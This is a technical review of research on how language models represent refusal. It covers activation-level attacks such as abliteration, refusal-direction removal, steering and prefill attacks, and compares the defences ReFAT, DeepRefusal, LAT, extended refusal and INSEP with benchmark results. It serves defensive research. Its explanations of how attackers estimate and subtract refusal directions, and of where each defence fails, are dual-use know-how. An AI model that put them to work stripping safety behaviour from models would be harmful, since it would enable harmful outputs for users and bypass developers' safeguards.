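After Ravfogel and colleagues applied 35 rounds of INLP to word vectors, linear classifiers could predict gender no better than chance. A small neural network trained on the same vectors still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. A support vector machine with a radial kernel, which is also nonlinear, did no better than chance. A defender who had tried only the support vector machine would have wrongly concluded that the information was gone.

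Information that survives linear erasure can help defend against steering. A transformer's later layers are nonlinear, so they could use it to keep refusing even after the average activations for harmful and harmless requests have become equal. But an attacker can also train a nonlinear classifier and use it to look for changes that make a harmful request resemble a harmless one.

Belrose and colleagues doubt that any general method can hide a concept from every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information, unless the defender knows in detail how the data are generated. They note that, in the worst case, activations could contain a concept in encrypted form. They also cite earlier work in which erasing a concept to defeat one family of nonlinear classifiers gave poor protection against another.

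### Nonlinear erasure and its independence assumption

Simai and colleagues (October 2026) offer a guarantee against all classifiers, but they make the strong assumption that an activation is determined by two statistically independent parts, the concept and everything else.

The method trains an encoder to compress the activation into a code, and a decoder to rebuild the activation from the code and the concept's value. Training minimises the rebuilding error plus a penalty for any statistical dependence between the code and the concept. The encoder does not need to store the concept, because the decoder receives it separately. If rebuilding is perfect and the code is fully independent of the concept, the code contains everything in the activation except the concept. The proof does not guarantee that training will meet these two conditions.

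On BERT's activations for biographies, a neural network with five hidden layers could identify gender from the erased code only about 56% of the time, close to chance. Profession could still be predicted with about 74% accuracy. At a similar level of erasure, profession accuracy was about 56% and 61% for two versions of Obliviator, the previous leading method.

To test what happens when the assumption fails, the researchers generated artificial data from three hidden quantities and tied the concept to the first with increasing strength. Erasure succeeded at every strength, with classifier accuracy staying near the chance level of 25%. However, the first quantity became gradually harder to recover from the code as its link to the concept grew stronger. The other two remained almost fully recoverable.

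Harmfulness is probably related to other features of a request. Questions about nerve agents are harmful more often than questions about gardening, so a code that revealed nothing about harmfulness would also have to lose some information about the subject. The paper's closest test concerns toxic language in Qwen2.5 7B, where the topic of a prompt alone predicted toxicity with 71.4% accuracy. New classifiers identified toxicity in 86.8% of the original activations and in 77.1% after the networks had converted them to the non-toxic setting.

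Fully replacing the activations in this way also made the model's text unusable, because small reconstruction errors accumulated from token to token. A larger code worked better, reducing average toxicity from 0.163 to 0.050, but the text was still less fluent than the original model's. The version that produced fluent text keeps the original activation and adds the change calculated by the decoder, so it is a form of steering and no longer really erases the information.

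Simai and colleagues also considered an adversary who knows the edit and reverses it. MiMiC, one simpler method, reduced toxicity detection to 71.3%, but detection rose to 84.9% after the researchers reversed its edit. Their own conversion has no exact inverse because the code is smaller than the activation. In an open-weight model, though, an attacker could ignore the code and read the activation before it enters the encoder. The decoder can also steer the model, and the researchers acknowledge that it can do so towards a harmful concept as well as away from one.

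### Concentrating the harmful concept

In *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) took the different approach of making harmfulness more linear, so that simple interventions can control it. They motivated this with a theorem that perfect nonlinear erasure always does more damage than replacing every activation with the overall average.

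The theorem is too strong as stated. If activations have a harm coordinate and an independent chemistry coordinate, replacing only the harm coordinate with its average erases harmfulness completely, leaves the chemistry coordinate unchanged, and moves the activations less than replacing both. Erasure does remove useful information when the concept overlaps with other content, and Simai and colleagues' simulation illustrates this weaker claim.

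The practical method, concept concentration (COCA), does not depend on the theorem. GPT-4o rewrites ordinary refusals so that each one first reasons about the request, names and checks any unsafe concepts, and then refuses. Yang and colleagues trained models on 10,000 harmful requests paired with these rewritten refusals, along with 60,000 helpful examples. They combined this with existing interventions such as LoFiT, which adds learned vectors to the outputs of a model's attention heads.

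When Llama-3.1 8B was fine-tuned with LoFiT on ordinary refusals, six kinds of jailbreak succeeded 44.9% of the time on average. With the rewritten refusals, the figure fell to 10.4%, and average scores in mathematics and coding rose slightly, from 43.6% to 44.3%. For Qwen2.5 7B, the jailbreak success rate fell from 40.0% to 16.9%, and the model refused fewer harmless requests.

It is less clear that the gain comes from making the concept more linear. LoFiT combined with SRG, another method that trains models to reason about safety, reached 17.1% on Llama and 18.6% on Qwen, so much of the benefit may come from reasoning before answering. Two results favour the researchers' explanation. A plot of Llama's activations shows harmful and helpful prompts separating more clearly after the researchers' training, and replacing the specific concepts with one generic phrase made all six jailbreaks more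 successful.

Clearer separation could help an attacker who has access to the activations. Yang and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that training aligns the covariance between activations and harmfulness with the weight vector the model uses to detect harmful concepts. For a two-valued concept, that covariance is the difference in means multiplied by a constant. The difference in means, which is the usual estimate of a concept's direction, would therefore point in the same direction as the weight vector. Removing that direction from the activations would make the detector's score constant.

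A real model might be harder to attack than this suggests. Once it has written that a request involves an unsafe concept, later tokens can attend to those words, even if an attacker has weakened the original signal. The attacker would also have to suppress that statement or supply a false one through a prefill attack. Yang and colleagues tested COCA only against jailbreaks that change the prompt, not against steering.

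### Removing a concept during fine-tuning

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) uses projection to control what a model learns. Fine-tuning data often fit more than one rule, so a model trained on insecure code might learn only to write such code, or it might develop emergent misalignment. With CAFT, a developer finds directions for the unwanted concepts and projects them out of the activations throughout fine-tuning, so the model learns to fit the data using other concepts. The developer doesn't have to change the data or know in which situations the model would later misbehave.

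In *Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation*, Casademunt and colleagues (2025) tested an early version of the method on two tasks. In the first, gender was a misleading clue to the right answer, and the method stopped the model from relying on it. In the second, each prompt contained two multiple-choice questions and the model had to learn which one to answer. The method succeeded in 10 of 16 variants.

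The fuller paper, *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, adds emergent misalignment as a third task. Its summary reports that models learned to write insecure code without becoming misaligned, and that the method can reduce reliance on a misleading clue even when every training example contains it.

These tasks measure how a model generalises when nobody tampers with its activations. They do not test resistance to steering, and there is reason to expect little resistance. When a layer multiplies a projected activation h by a matrix W, each training example changes W by a multiple of an error vector times hᵀ. Because h has no component along the removed direction r̂, this change does not affect Wr̂, the layer's response to that direction. Normalisation steps between the projection and W make this only approximate. Fine-tuning therefore leaves the original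 response largely in place, and an attacker who adds r̂ back can still use it. To make the layer insensitive to r̂, a developer would have to vary the amount of r̂ during training and require the same answer each time.

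## Training refusal to survive the removal of its direction

Four defences train a model to keep refusing after its refusal direction is removed, which concept ablation fine-tuning does not do. Refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT), DeepRefusal and latent adversarial training (LAT) disturb the model's activations while it learns to refuse. Extended-refusal fine-tuning changes the wording of the refusals instead. All four are meant to keep the model's outputs stable, rather than its internal representations.

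| Defence | What varies during training | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| ReFAT | The refusal direction, which training keeps re-estimating | The method of estimating it |
| DeepRefusal | The layers and tokens that lose the direction, and the opening of the answer | The direction |
| Extended refusal | The topic and reasons in each refusal | The three-part form of the refusal |
| LAT | The perturbation, which training searches for afresh | Its maximum size and its location |

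### ReFAT and the moving estimate

In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (2024), Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues measured how four kinds of successful jailbreak prompt shifted a model's average activation on harmful requests. The shift pointed largely against the refusal direction, and restoring the usual component along that direction stopped the jailbreaks from working. Training a model to keep refusing when the direction is removed might therefore also protect it against jailbreak prompts, which anyone can type.

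ReFAT minimises the following loss, averaged over the training examples:

loss = −p × log P(refusal | harmful request, direction removed) − (1 − p) × log P(refusal | harmful request) − log P(helpful answer | harmless request)

Here p is the probability that training removes the direction from a harmful example. The first two terms reward refusal with and without the direction, and the third keeps the model helpful. Fine-tuning changes the activations, so an estimate of the direction soon goes out of date. ReFAT therefore recomputes it every four steps, as the difference in mean activations at each layer between 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests.

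The main test used a removal attack that also corrects for the average position of harmless prompts. The table shows the share of harmful requests each model answered under this attack.

| | Llama-3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 53.3% | 85.6% | 92.8% |
| Ordinary refusal training | 50.8% | 70.0% | 44.2% |
| ReFAT | 10.4% | 21.1% | 18.8% |

Ordinary refusal training used the same data without removing the refusal direction, so the difference between the last two rows comes from the removal. Llama-3 with ReFAT answered 7.6% of harmful requests without an attack, so the attack added only about 3 points. ReFAT also reduced the success rate of optimised jailbreak suffixes on Llama-3 from 27.1% to 13.3%.

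The drawbacks were small. MMLU scores changed by less than a point, and Llama-3's score on MT-Bench, a ten-point rating of conversational answers, fell from 7.24 to 6.98. Mistral answered 88.4% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, down from 92.4%, while the other two models' rates hardly changed. Training needed about 50% more forward passes than ordinary fine-tuning but no extra backward passes.

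Yu and colleagues argue that removing the refusal direction approximates the worst change an attacker could make. Their evidence is that removing refusal directions from the last few layers did more damage than removing nearly any of 99 random directions. But removing a random direction in a space of thousands of dimensions is usually a weak attack, so a deliberate search might still find a worse direction.

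Some optimised suffixes still got past ReFAT by pushing Llama-3 into Italian or slang, far from the standard English prompts used to estimate the refusal direction. In a later comparison across eight models, ReFAT did worse than no defence.

### DeepRefusal and random removal

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, wanted a model that could recover its refusal after losing it, either inside the network or partway through an answer. They estimate one refusal direction from the original model, check that it controls refusal, and keep it for the whole of training. They then remove it at random:

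h → h − Q × M × r̂r̂ᵀh

Training draws Q once for each layer and M once for each token at that layer. Each equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. At the chosen p = 0.5, removal affects about a quarter of all combinations of layer and token. Because the removal is patchy, later layers can write the missing signal back into the residual stream, which lowers the loss. In some examples, training also inserts the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer and requires the model to refuse from there.

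The researchers trained four models on 2,000 harmful requests, 4,000 ordinary conversations and 500 borderline requests. On Llama-3 8B they obtained these results, with a removal attack that re-estimated the direction on each defended model:

| Training | Removal attack | Prefill attack | MT-Bench | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 86.8% | 6.89 | – |
| Ordinary refusal training | 83.5% | 82.7% | 6.27 | 39.5% |
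| Refusal training with harmful openings | 77.7% | 3.0% | 6.28 | 20.0% |
| DeepRefusal without harmful openings | 0.0% | 83.7% | 5.62 | – |
| LAT | 91.0% | 0.0% | 6.52 | 28.5% |
| DeepRefusal | 0.2% | 0.4% | 5.94 | 29.0% |

The two parts of DeepRefusal protect against different attacks. Randomly removing the refusal direction during training stops the removal attack but leaves the prefill attack almost as effective as before, and training on harmful openings does the reverse.

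Results varied more on other models. The success rate of removing the refusal direction fell from 78.9% to zero on Gemma 7B, but only from 90.4% to 36.9% on Llama-2 7B. On Mistral 7B, a jailbreak that disguises requests as code still worked 73.5% of the time. MMLU scores stayed within a point of the original on every model, but MT-Bench scores fell by 0.4 to 1.0, so users would probably notice a difference in conversation.

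The amount of removal also needs tuning. At p = 0.3, the removal attack still succeeded 73.5% of the time. At p = 0.7, it never succeeded, but the model refused 40.5% of harmless test requests, compared with 28.5% at p = 0.5. These requests are deliberately borderline, so the refusal rates overstate what an ordinary user would see.

ReFAT recomputes the refusal direction during training, while DeepRefusal keeps it fixed. When Xie and colleagues tried recomputing it in DeepRefusal, the removal attack succeeded 75.8% of the time on Llama-3. They found the recomputed direction unstable and report that it often failed to control refusal. But prefill attacks also succeeded 76.2% of the time in this variant, compared with 3.0% after training with harmful openings alone. Something besides the changing direction may therefore have gone wrong, so the result is weak evidence against ReFAT.

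### Longer refusals

In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) suspected that refusal is easy to remove because most refusals are short and nearly identical. Chat models tend to open with a phrase like "I cannot provide", whatever the request. They expected this uniformity to concentrate the refusal signal, which longer refusals would spread over more directions.

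The researchers had GPT-4o write refusals to 4,289 harmful prompts. Each refusal gives a neutral overview of the topic, declines the request, and explains the ethical reasons. They fine-tuned three small models on these refusals and 5,711 ordinary examples. Training used the standard objective, which raises the probability of each target answer, and included no attacks on the activations.

They then abliterated both the original and the fine-tuned models, estimating new directions for each. They tried every candidate direction and kept the one that reduced refusals most while leaving at least 70% of answers coherent.

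| | Llama-2 7B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, original model after abliteration | 20.7% | 15.1% | 13.6% |
| Refusals, extended-refusal model after abliteration | 92.7% | 90.9% | 96.7% |
| MMLU, original model | 47.5 | 65.6 | 60.9 |
| MMLU, extended-refusal model | 46.4 | 65.0 | 59.6 |
| MMLU, extended-refusal model after abliteration | 41.8 | 64.5 | 54.4 |

Before any attack, the defence lowers MMLU scores by about a point and makes refusals longer. Abliteration then damages two of the three defended models, which further deters an attacker who wants a capable model. The third, Qwen 3B, keeps almost all its ability and still refuses.

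The explanation for why the defence works is less well supported than the finding that it does. Abu Shairah and colleagues point out that abliteration shrinks the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts more in the original models than in the defended ones. On Llama-2, the distance fell from 112 to 83 in the original model and from 75 to 61 in the defended one. But after the attack, the original model had mostly stopped refusing at a distance of 83, while the defended model still refused at 61, so the distance between the averages cannot explain which model refuses.

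Another possible explanation is timing. The attack estimates its direction from prompt tokens just before the answer starts. An ordinary chat model is about to refuse at that point, but an extended-refusal model first writes a neutral overview and refuses only a paragraph later. The attack may therefore miss much of the refusal signal, and an adaptive attacker could estimate a direction from tokens inside the answer instead.

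The scoring may also overstate the defence's success. The judge classified answers only as safe or unsafe, so a harmless overview could count as a refusal even if the model never refused. A second classifier, Llama Guard, gave similar refusal rates of 89% to 95%, but it would share this weakness because it also judges safety.

### LAT and the search for the worst perturbation

LAT doesn't need an estimate of the refusal direction. It adds a perturbation δ to the activations at a chosen layer and solves two nested problems:

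minimise over the weights: [maximum over δ, with length(δ) ≤ ε, of loss(correct answer | h + δ)]

The inner search in latent adversarial training (LAT) uses gradients to find the activation perturbation δ, within a size limit ε, that makes the correct answer least likely. The outer step changes the weights so that the model answers correctly despite δ. A later, targeted version looks for perturbations that produce particular harmful answers. Because δ can point in any direction, LAT should in principle cover directions that a difference in means would miss.

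Abbas and colleagues tested this on Llama-2 7B, with perturbations at the fourth layer. They compared the LAT model with the original chat model and with a third model trained similarly, but with perturbations to the input embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer). They attacked each model with its own refusal direction and with the directions from the original and LAT models. The table shows how often each model still refused harmful requests after the attack.

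| Source of the direction | Original model | Embedding-trained model | LAT model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model under attack | 20.4% | 38.1% | 16.9% |
| The original model | 20.4% | 24.0% | 25.8% |
| The LAT model | 10.8% | 13.7% | 16.9% |

Abbas and colleagues conclude that LAT helps against directions from other models but makes a model more vulnerable to its own. The first claim holds only for the original model's direction, and the evidence for both claims is weak. The LAT model's refusal rate was 25.8% under the original model's direction and 16.9% under its own, compared with the original model's 20.4%, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap in both comparisons. The LAT direction is clearly the more effective attack, since it left fewer refusals than the original model's direction in all three models, and none of those intervals overlap.

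LAT concentrated the refusal signal, although the researchers had expected the training to scatter it. They compared activations on paired harmful and harmless prompts, and found that the two most important directions accounted for about 74% of the variation in the differences in the LAT model, against 54% in the original and 49% in the embedding-trained model. This concentration makes the signal easier for an attacker to estimate.

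LAT also gave little protection against removal in two other tests, both on Llama-3 8B. Attack success fell from 53.3% to 45.0% in Yu and colleagues' test, and from 92.5% to 91.0% in Xie and colleagues' test. In the second test, LAT stopped prefill attacks completely, but it also lowered the school mathematics score from 75.4% to 60.4%. LAT is probably weak against removal because of the size limit on the changes used in training. Removal deletes the whole component along a direction at every layer and token, which can be a much larger change than any of those.

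### Protection against one estimate

The main objection to training against removal, raised by Brugere and colleagues, is that the protection may not extend beyond the estimate of the direction used in training. The earlier two-dimensional example, with a third coordinate added as a backup, shows how this could happen. The model refuses whenever the first or third coordinate exceeds 2. If training always removes the first coordinate, the model learns to rely on the third. Harmful prompts then average (4, 2, 4) and harmless ones (0, 2, 0).

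An attacker who uses the old direction, (1, 0, 0), moves a harmful request from (5, 1, 5) to (0, 1, 5), and the model still refuses. But an attacker who estimates a new difference in means gets (4, 0, 4), which contains both signals equally. Removing that direction moves the request to (0, 1, 0), and the model answers. Removing one direction disables both the original signal and its backup because they always rise and fall together.

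DeepRefusal on Llama-2 behaves like this example. Attacks using the refusal direction from the original model never succeeded against it, but attacks using a newly estimated direction succeeded 36.9% of the time. ReFAT keeps updating its estimate of the direction to avoid this problem.

However, a direction newly estimated from the defended model is sometimes less effective in an attack than one from another model. The embedding-trained Llama-2 refused 38.1% of requests after an attack with its own direction but only 13.7% after an attack with LAT's direction, so much of its apparent robustness came from a poor estimate. Xie and colleagues found a larger gap with circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts the activations behind harmful answers. Attacks on a defended Llama-3 succeeded 1.2% of the time with a direction from the defended model and 48.0% of the time with the direction from the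 original model. A test that uses only one estimate can therefore badly understate the risk, whichever estimate it is.

Xie and colleagues tested DeepRefusal more broadly on Llama-3, constructing the refusal direction in five ways: the two differences in means, the boundary of a trained classifier, and two methods that look for several separate refusal directions. Attack success ranged from 46.8% to 92.5% on the original model but never exceeded 1.3% on the defended one. This is good evidence that training against one direction can protect against others, at least on this model.

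However, all five attacks remove one direction at a time. Removing several together would be a harder test. In Li and Kasneci's work on steering vectors, a learned direction affected safety far more than the difference in means did, which suggests that a direction chosen to defeat the defended model would also be a harder test.

### One refusal direction or several

How much these defences can achieve depends on how a model represents refusal. Suppose the first coordinate in the example responds only to weapons requests and the third only to fraud. Weapons requests lie at (5, 1, 0), fraud requests at (0, 1, 5) and harmless ones at (0, 1, 0). With equal numbers of each kind of harmful request, the difference in means is (2.5, 0, 2.5). Removing that direction moves a weapons request to (2.5, 1, −2.5). The first coordinate is still above 2, so the model refuses. The removal fails because the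 difference in means averages two separate signals. An attacker who cares only about weapons could leave out the fraud prompts and find exactly the right direction.

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) presents evidence that models have several refusal directions. It describes refusal as a concept cone, the set of all weighted sums of a few basic directions where no weight is negative. Every direction inside the cone affects refusal, and the difference in means is only one of them.

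Directions at right angles to each other may still not work separately, because later layers can mix them. The study therefore uses a stricter condition called representational independence, under which removing one direction leaves the model's activations along the other almost unchanged. On Gemma 2 2B, a search found a direction that was independent of the difference-in-means direction in this sense and still controlled refusal. Repeating the search gave further directions, each independent of all the earlier ones and better at breaking refusal than random vectors.

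Attack success fell as the search continued. This may be because the model has only a few independent refusal mechanisms, or because the growing list of conditions made the search harder. The distinction matters for defence because a small number of mechanisms would be much easier to cover in training.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* estimates separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal. Most pairs have a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few are close to zero, yet steering along any of the directions gives nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. A possible reason, based on analysis with sparse autoencoders, is that the different kinds of refusal share a core set of features, while each adds its own features that shape the style of the answer. The choice of direction therefore affects how the model refuses more than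 whether it refuses.

Removing one direction nevertheless leaves several components of refusal in place. Simple geometry can explain why adding a vector may work when removing a direction does not. If two unit directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, adding a vector along the first also moves the activation half as far along the second, so doubling the vector's strength produces the full movement along the second. Removing the first direction from a signal that lies along the second still leaves √(1 − 0.5²), or about 87%, of the signal's length. A model whose refusal is spread across several directions could therefore resist removal but still be steered by an added vector that opposes the component those directions share. The four defences' main tests against activation attacks all use removal, so they don't cover added vectors.

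Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, so training with the refusal direction removed could teach later layers to refuse based on the harmfulness signal. This would explain how ReFAT and DeepRefusal work without having to build a new detector of harm. Attackers could then target the harmfulness signal too, and the refusal direction, usually computed as a difference in means, may already include part of it.

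### Whether the training method decides resistance

Yu and colleagues' comparison with ordinary refusal training shows that including the attack in training can greatly change a model's resistance to it. It is less clear whether common training methods, which don't include the attack, also differ in the resistance they produce. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three such methods on Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 9B and Qwen3 8B. The first, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model to imitate example answers. The second adds written reasoning about whether the request is safe. The third, ORPO, trains on pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one.

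The training method changed where and how the models computed refusal. In all three models, supervised fine-tuning and ORPO produced refusal directions that were more similar to each other than to the one from reasoning-based training. In Llama and Qwen, the refusal signal grew gradually through the layers after reasoning-based training but peaked in the middle layers after the other two methods.

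Most of the steering experiments pushed models towards refusal, to see whether this would correct unsafe behaviour. Three pushed away from refusal, to reduce over-refusal, and are more informative about an attack. Two of these steered whole layers. In Gemma trained with ORPO, refusals of harmless requests fell from 31.6% to 20.4%, while the success of jailbreak prompts rose from 3.2% to at most 5.2%. In Qwen after supervised fine-tuning, refusals of harmless requests fell from 63.6% to 44.0%, and jailbreak success rose from 31.2% to 39.6%. The third steered a single attention head in the ORPO-trained Gemma. Refusals of harmless requests rose slightly, from 30.8% to 33.2%, and jailbreak success never exceeded 4.8%.

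Gemma with ORPO looks more resistant, but we can't tell from these figures whether ORPO is the reason. The two whole-layer experiments used different models and training methods. Each was a single run on 250 jailbreak prompts, so a change of two points amounts to five prompts. ORPO was also trained on 11,179 pairs from a safety dataset, while the other methods used 20,000 examples, four fifths of them harmless. Nguyen and colleagues did not test removal, the attack that the four defences were designed to survive.

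They conclude that no method delivered all three properties they wanted: refusal that doesn't depend on a few components, safety that steering can increase without harming ability, and behaviour that developers can correct with small edits. In an open-weight model, the last property also helps attackers, who can use the same small edits. In Gemma after supervised fine-tuning, steering the most influential attention head hardly changed jailbreak success, apparently because other components compensated. This makes the model harder for developers to correct, but it could also help the model resist attacks.

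Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, went back further and built control into pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Their argument starts from how an ordinary model predicts the next token:

P(next token | text) = sum over f of P(next token | text, f) × P(f | text)

Here f stands for features of the coming text, such as its subject or style. An ordinary model has to infer f from the text so far, so anyone who writes part of that text can influence what it infers. Castillo and colleagues instead supplied f through a separate encoder when they trained Mancelle-3B. The part of the model that generates text can read from this encoder but cannot write to it.

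The researchers tested whether a concept they had steered the model to express would survive an attack. The test did not measure whether a model keeps refusing, but it bears on whether early training can protect a behaviour. Against hostile instructions optimised by another language model, Mancelle-3B kept 92% or 88% of its concept score, depending on how the researchers set the control signal. Qwen2.5 3B, steered with an ordinary prompt, kept 26%.

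The advantage largely disappeared when the attacker could change activations. Castillo and colleagues subtracted a difference-in-means direction for the concept from the residual stream, and counted only attacks that left the text at least 80% as fluent as before. The attack removed up to 39% of Mancelle-3B's concept score. For ordinary models, it removed 51% to 65% when the concept came from a difference-in-means steering vector, and 10% to 43% when it came from other methods, including prompts and fine-tuning. Mancelle-3B was therefore in the middle of the range for ordinary models, although its builders had designed control into it from the start.

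The design explains both results. Hostile text cannot overwrite the encoder's signal. But that signal must enter the residual stream to affect the output, and an attacker with access to activations can subtract it there. Anyone with the weights can also feed the encoder a different signal.

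## Making harmful and harmless prompts overlap along the refusal direction

ReFAT and DeepRefusal leave harmful and harmless prompts far apart along the refusal direction and train the model to refuse without that direction. INSEP (from "inseparability"), by Brugere and colleagues, instead fine-tunes a model to make harmful and harmless prompts overlap along the difference in means that attackers measure. It also trains the model to keep refusing the harmful prompts and answering the harmless ones. This makes INSEP the most direct test of entangling as a defence.

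### The separability ratio

Two groups of activations can overlap because their averages are close or because each group varies widely. INSEP's measure of separability takes both into account. Let p = r̂ᵀh be an activation's position along the estimated refusal direction. Then:

d = (mean of p over harmful prompts − mean of p over harmless prompts)² ÷ (variance of p over harmful prompts + variance of p over harmless prompts)

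Suppose harmful prompts average 4 on the harm coordinate, harmless ones average 0, and each group has a variance of 1. Then d = (4 − 0)² ÷ (1 + 1) = 8. If training brings the averages to 1 apart and raises both variances to 4, d falls to 1² ÷ (4 + 4) = 0.125. Training can't reduce d just by shrinking all the activations, because dividing them by ten would divide both the top and bottom of the fraction by 100.

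INSEP computes d at every layer and, by default, reduces it at the layer where it is currently largest. INSEP also recomputes r̂ for each batch of prompts, because an attacker can estimate a new direction from the defended model.

### Choosing the most separable prompts

Equal averages over a random batch could still leave some kinds of harmful prompt easy to tell apart, as in the earlier example of chemistry and financial requests that differed in opposite directions. INSEP therefore trains on the most separable prompts it can find:

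1. Draw 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts at random and compute their activations.
2. Rescale the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, which is called whitening. Then find the axis along which the harmful prompts lie farthest from the harmless average.
3. Choose the 64 harmful and 64 harmless prompts that give the largest separability along that axis.
4. Change the model's weights to reduce d for the chosen prompts, and start again with a new draw.

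The second step uses a single axis because activations have more dimensions than the batch has prompts, so some direction separates any batch perfectly. The third step can be done exactly, even though there are about 10³⁷ ways to choose 64 prompts out of 128. The best choice from each class is always 64 consecutive prompts along the axis, because filling a gap in a group reduces its spread. Each class has only 65 such groups, so there are 65² = 4,225 pairs to compare.

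This selection mattered little. On Qwen2.5-7B, choosing prompts and layers at random lowered the combined score for safety and usefulness only from 0.878 to 0.856. After removal of the difference in means, harm rose from 0.052 to 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Preserving refusals and ordinary answers

Reducing d on its own could teach the model to treat all requests alike. INSEP's loss therefore has three further terms, shown here with the default weights:

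loss = 4 × (d ÷ d₀) + 4 × R + 2 × C + 2 × P

Here d₀ is the separability before training. R measures how poorly the model predicts its original refusals of harmful prompts, and C does the same for its original answers to harmless prompts. The training data leave out prompts that the original model handled wrongly, so R and C don't reinforce its mistakes. P measures how poorly the model predicts a refusal after an agreeable opening, like those used in prefill attacks. Training uses 86 openings, none of which appear in the tests.

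Brugere and colleagues train a small set of added weights for 150 steps and leave the original weights fixed. They use 5,056 harmful prompts, including paraphrases and translations, and about 52,000 ordinary instructions. In an early comparison, training with ten times as many harmful prompts gave slightly worse results, mainly because the defended models refused more harmless requests.

### Comparison with six other defences

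Brugere and colleagues trained INSEP and six published defences on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, three times each, and attacked the resulting models in five ways. Four of the attacks edit the weights. The first removes the difference in means, and the second does the same but corrects for the average position of harmless prompts. The third removes several local directions, and the fourth searches automatically for the best direction-based edit. The fifth attack is the prefill attack. A classifier scored how harmful the models' responses were, using requests that appeared in neither the training data nor the attackers' prompts.

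The six other defences are ReFAT, LAT, circuit breakers, ART, AMRA and Booster. ART also trains models to keep refusing when a direction is removed. AMRA disguises the refusal signal, and Booster protects against harmful fine-tuning. The table gives averages over the models. The first two columns use the combined score described in the first section, with harm averaged over the five attacks in the first column and taken from the most harmful attack in the second.

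| | Score with average harm | Score with worst attack | Average harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.799 | 0.741 | 0.083 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.563 | 0.323 | 0.308 |
| ART | 0.556 | 0.403 | 0.352 |
| LAT | 0.517 | 0.215 | 0.225 |
| Booster | 0.474 | 0.225 | 0.377 |
| No defence | 0.469 | 0.170 | 0.499 |
| ReFAT | 0.391 | 0.230 | 0.586 |
| AMRA (seven models) | 0.378 | 0.326 | 0.162 |

INSEP had the highest average-harm score on all eight models. It also lost only 7% of its score when the attacker could pick the best attack, while LAT lost 58%. LAT almost completely stopped prefill attacks, but its average harm under the automated search was 0.506.

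Mistral-7B is the exception in the worst-case ranking, because circuit breakers scored higher than INSEP on it (0.581 against 0.559). Depending on the attack, harm on this model was 0.63 to 0.89 before INSEP and 0.23 to 0.37 after it, so every attack still had some success. Circuit breakers kept harm below 0.02, but only 62% of the model's responses were coherent. INSEP led the average-harm ranking on Mistral by a small margin, with 0.629 against 0.614 for ART.

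On six models, at least one other defence resulted in less harm than INSEP, but each time it had damaged the model. INSEP also increased refusals of harmless requests, most of all on Phi-4, where they rose from about 10% to 22%.

The competing defences might have done better under other conditions. Brugere and colleagues ran them at or near their published settings and had to rebuild ReFAT, ART and AMRA from the papers because no public code existed. ReFAT, for example, did much worse in this benchmark than in Yu and colleagues' own tests. The benchmark also leaves out DeepRefusal, which, like INSEP, trains models against both removal of the refusal direction and harmful openings to responses.

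To see how much the settings mattered, the researchers tried about 100 configurations each of INSEP and four rivals on Qwen2.5-7B. Tuning raised the score of circuit breakers from 0.459 to 0.763 and that of AMRA from 0.416 to 0.743. INSEP scored 0.864 at its default settings, so tuning the rivals cut its lead over the best of them from 0.257 to 0.101. With tuning, INSEP reached 0.949. These are the best results from single training runs, so they probably overstate how well all the methods perform.

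The tuned circuit breakers still had a harm score of 0.824 when the attacker simply removed the difference in means, a weakness that isn't visible in the average. Tuned AMRA never had a harm score above 0.025, but it refused about 16% of harmless requests and lost some general knowledge. With these figures, the worst-case formula gives AMRA about 0.73, close to the 0.776 for INSEP at its default settings but well below the roughly 0.93 for the best tuned INSEP. INSEP therefore still leads on this model, but by less than in the main ranking.

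### What the separability term adds

Brugere and colleagues also retrained INSEP on Qwen2.5-7B, leaving out one term of the loss each time. The middle columns show harm under three of the attacks.

| Version | Combined score | Difference in means removed | Local directions removed | Automated search | Coherent responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full INSEP | 0.878 | 0.052 | 0.076 | 0.076 | 100% |
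| No refusal term | 0.798 | 0.263 | 0.113 | 0.156 | 99% |
| No prefill term | 0.774 | 0.270 | 0.129 | 0.181 | 100% |
| No separability term | 0.705 | 0.381 | 0.391 | 0.439 | 100% |
| No ordinary-answer term | 0.486 | 0.030 | 0.015 | 0.063 | 59% |
| No defence | 0.471 | 0.801 | 0.197 | 0.847 | 99% |

Among the versions that still worked properly, leaving out the separability term weakened the defence most, raising harm at least fivefold under each of the three attacks shown. Entangling therefore provides protection that training on refusals doesn't.

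INSEP's distinctive part, the separability term, explains only some of its improvement over the undefended model. Without that term, INSEP still scored 0.705, keeping more than half of the improvement. ART, the best rival at default settings on this model, scored 0.607. Choosing prompts and layers at random as well lowered INSEP's score only to 0.692.

Without the ordinary-answer term, INSEP led to less harm than the full version under all five attacks, but it did so by breaking the model. About two fifths of the responses were incoherent. The MMLU score fell from 78% to 68%, a noticeable drop that gives little idea of how badly the model wrote.

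The prefill term may have given INSEP an advantage that most of its rivals lacked, so Brugere and colleagues ran two checks. Adding the term to ReFAT reduced its harm score under prefill attacks from 0.532 to 0.199, but INSEP scored only 0.062 even without the term. When they recalculated the ranking without prefill attacks, INSEP still led ART by 0.789 to 0.540, although ART moved slightly ahead on Mistral-7B.

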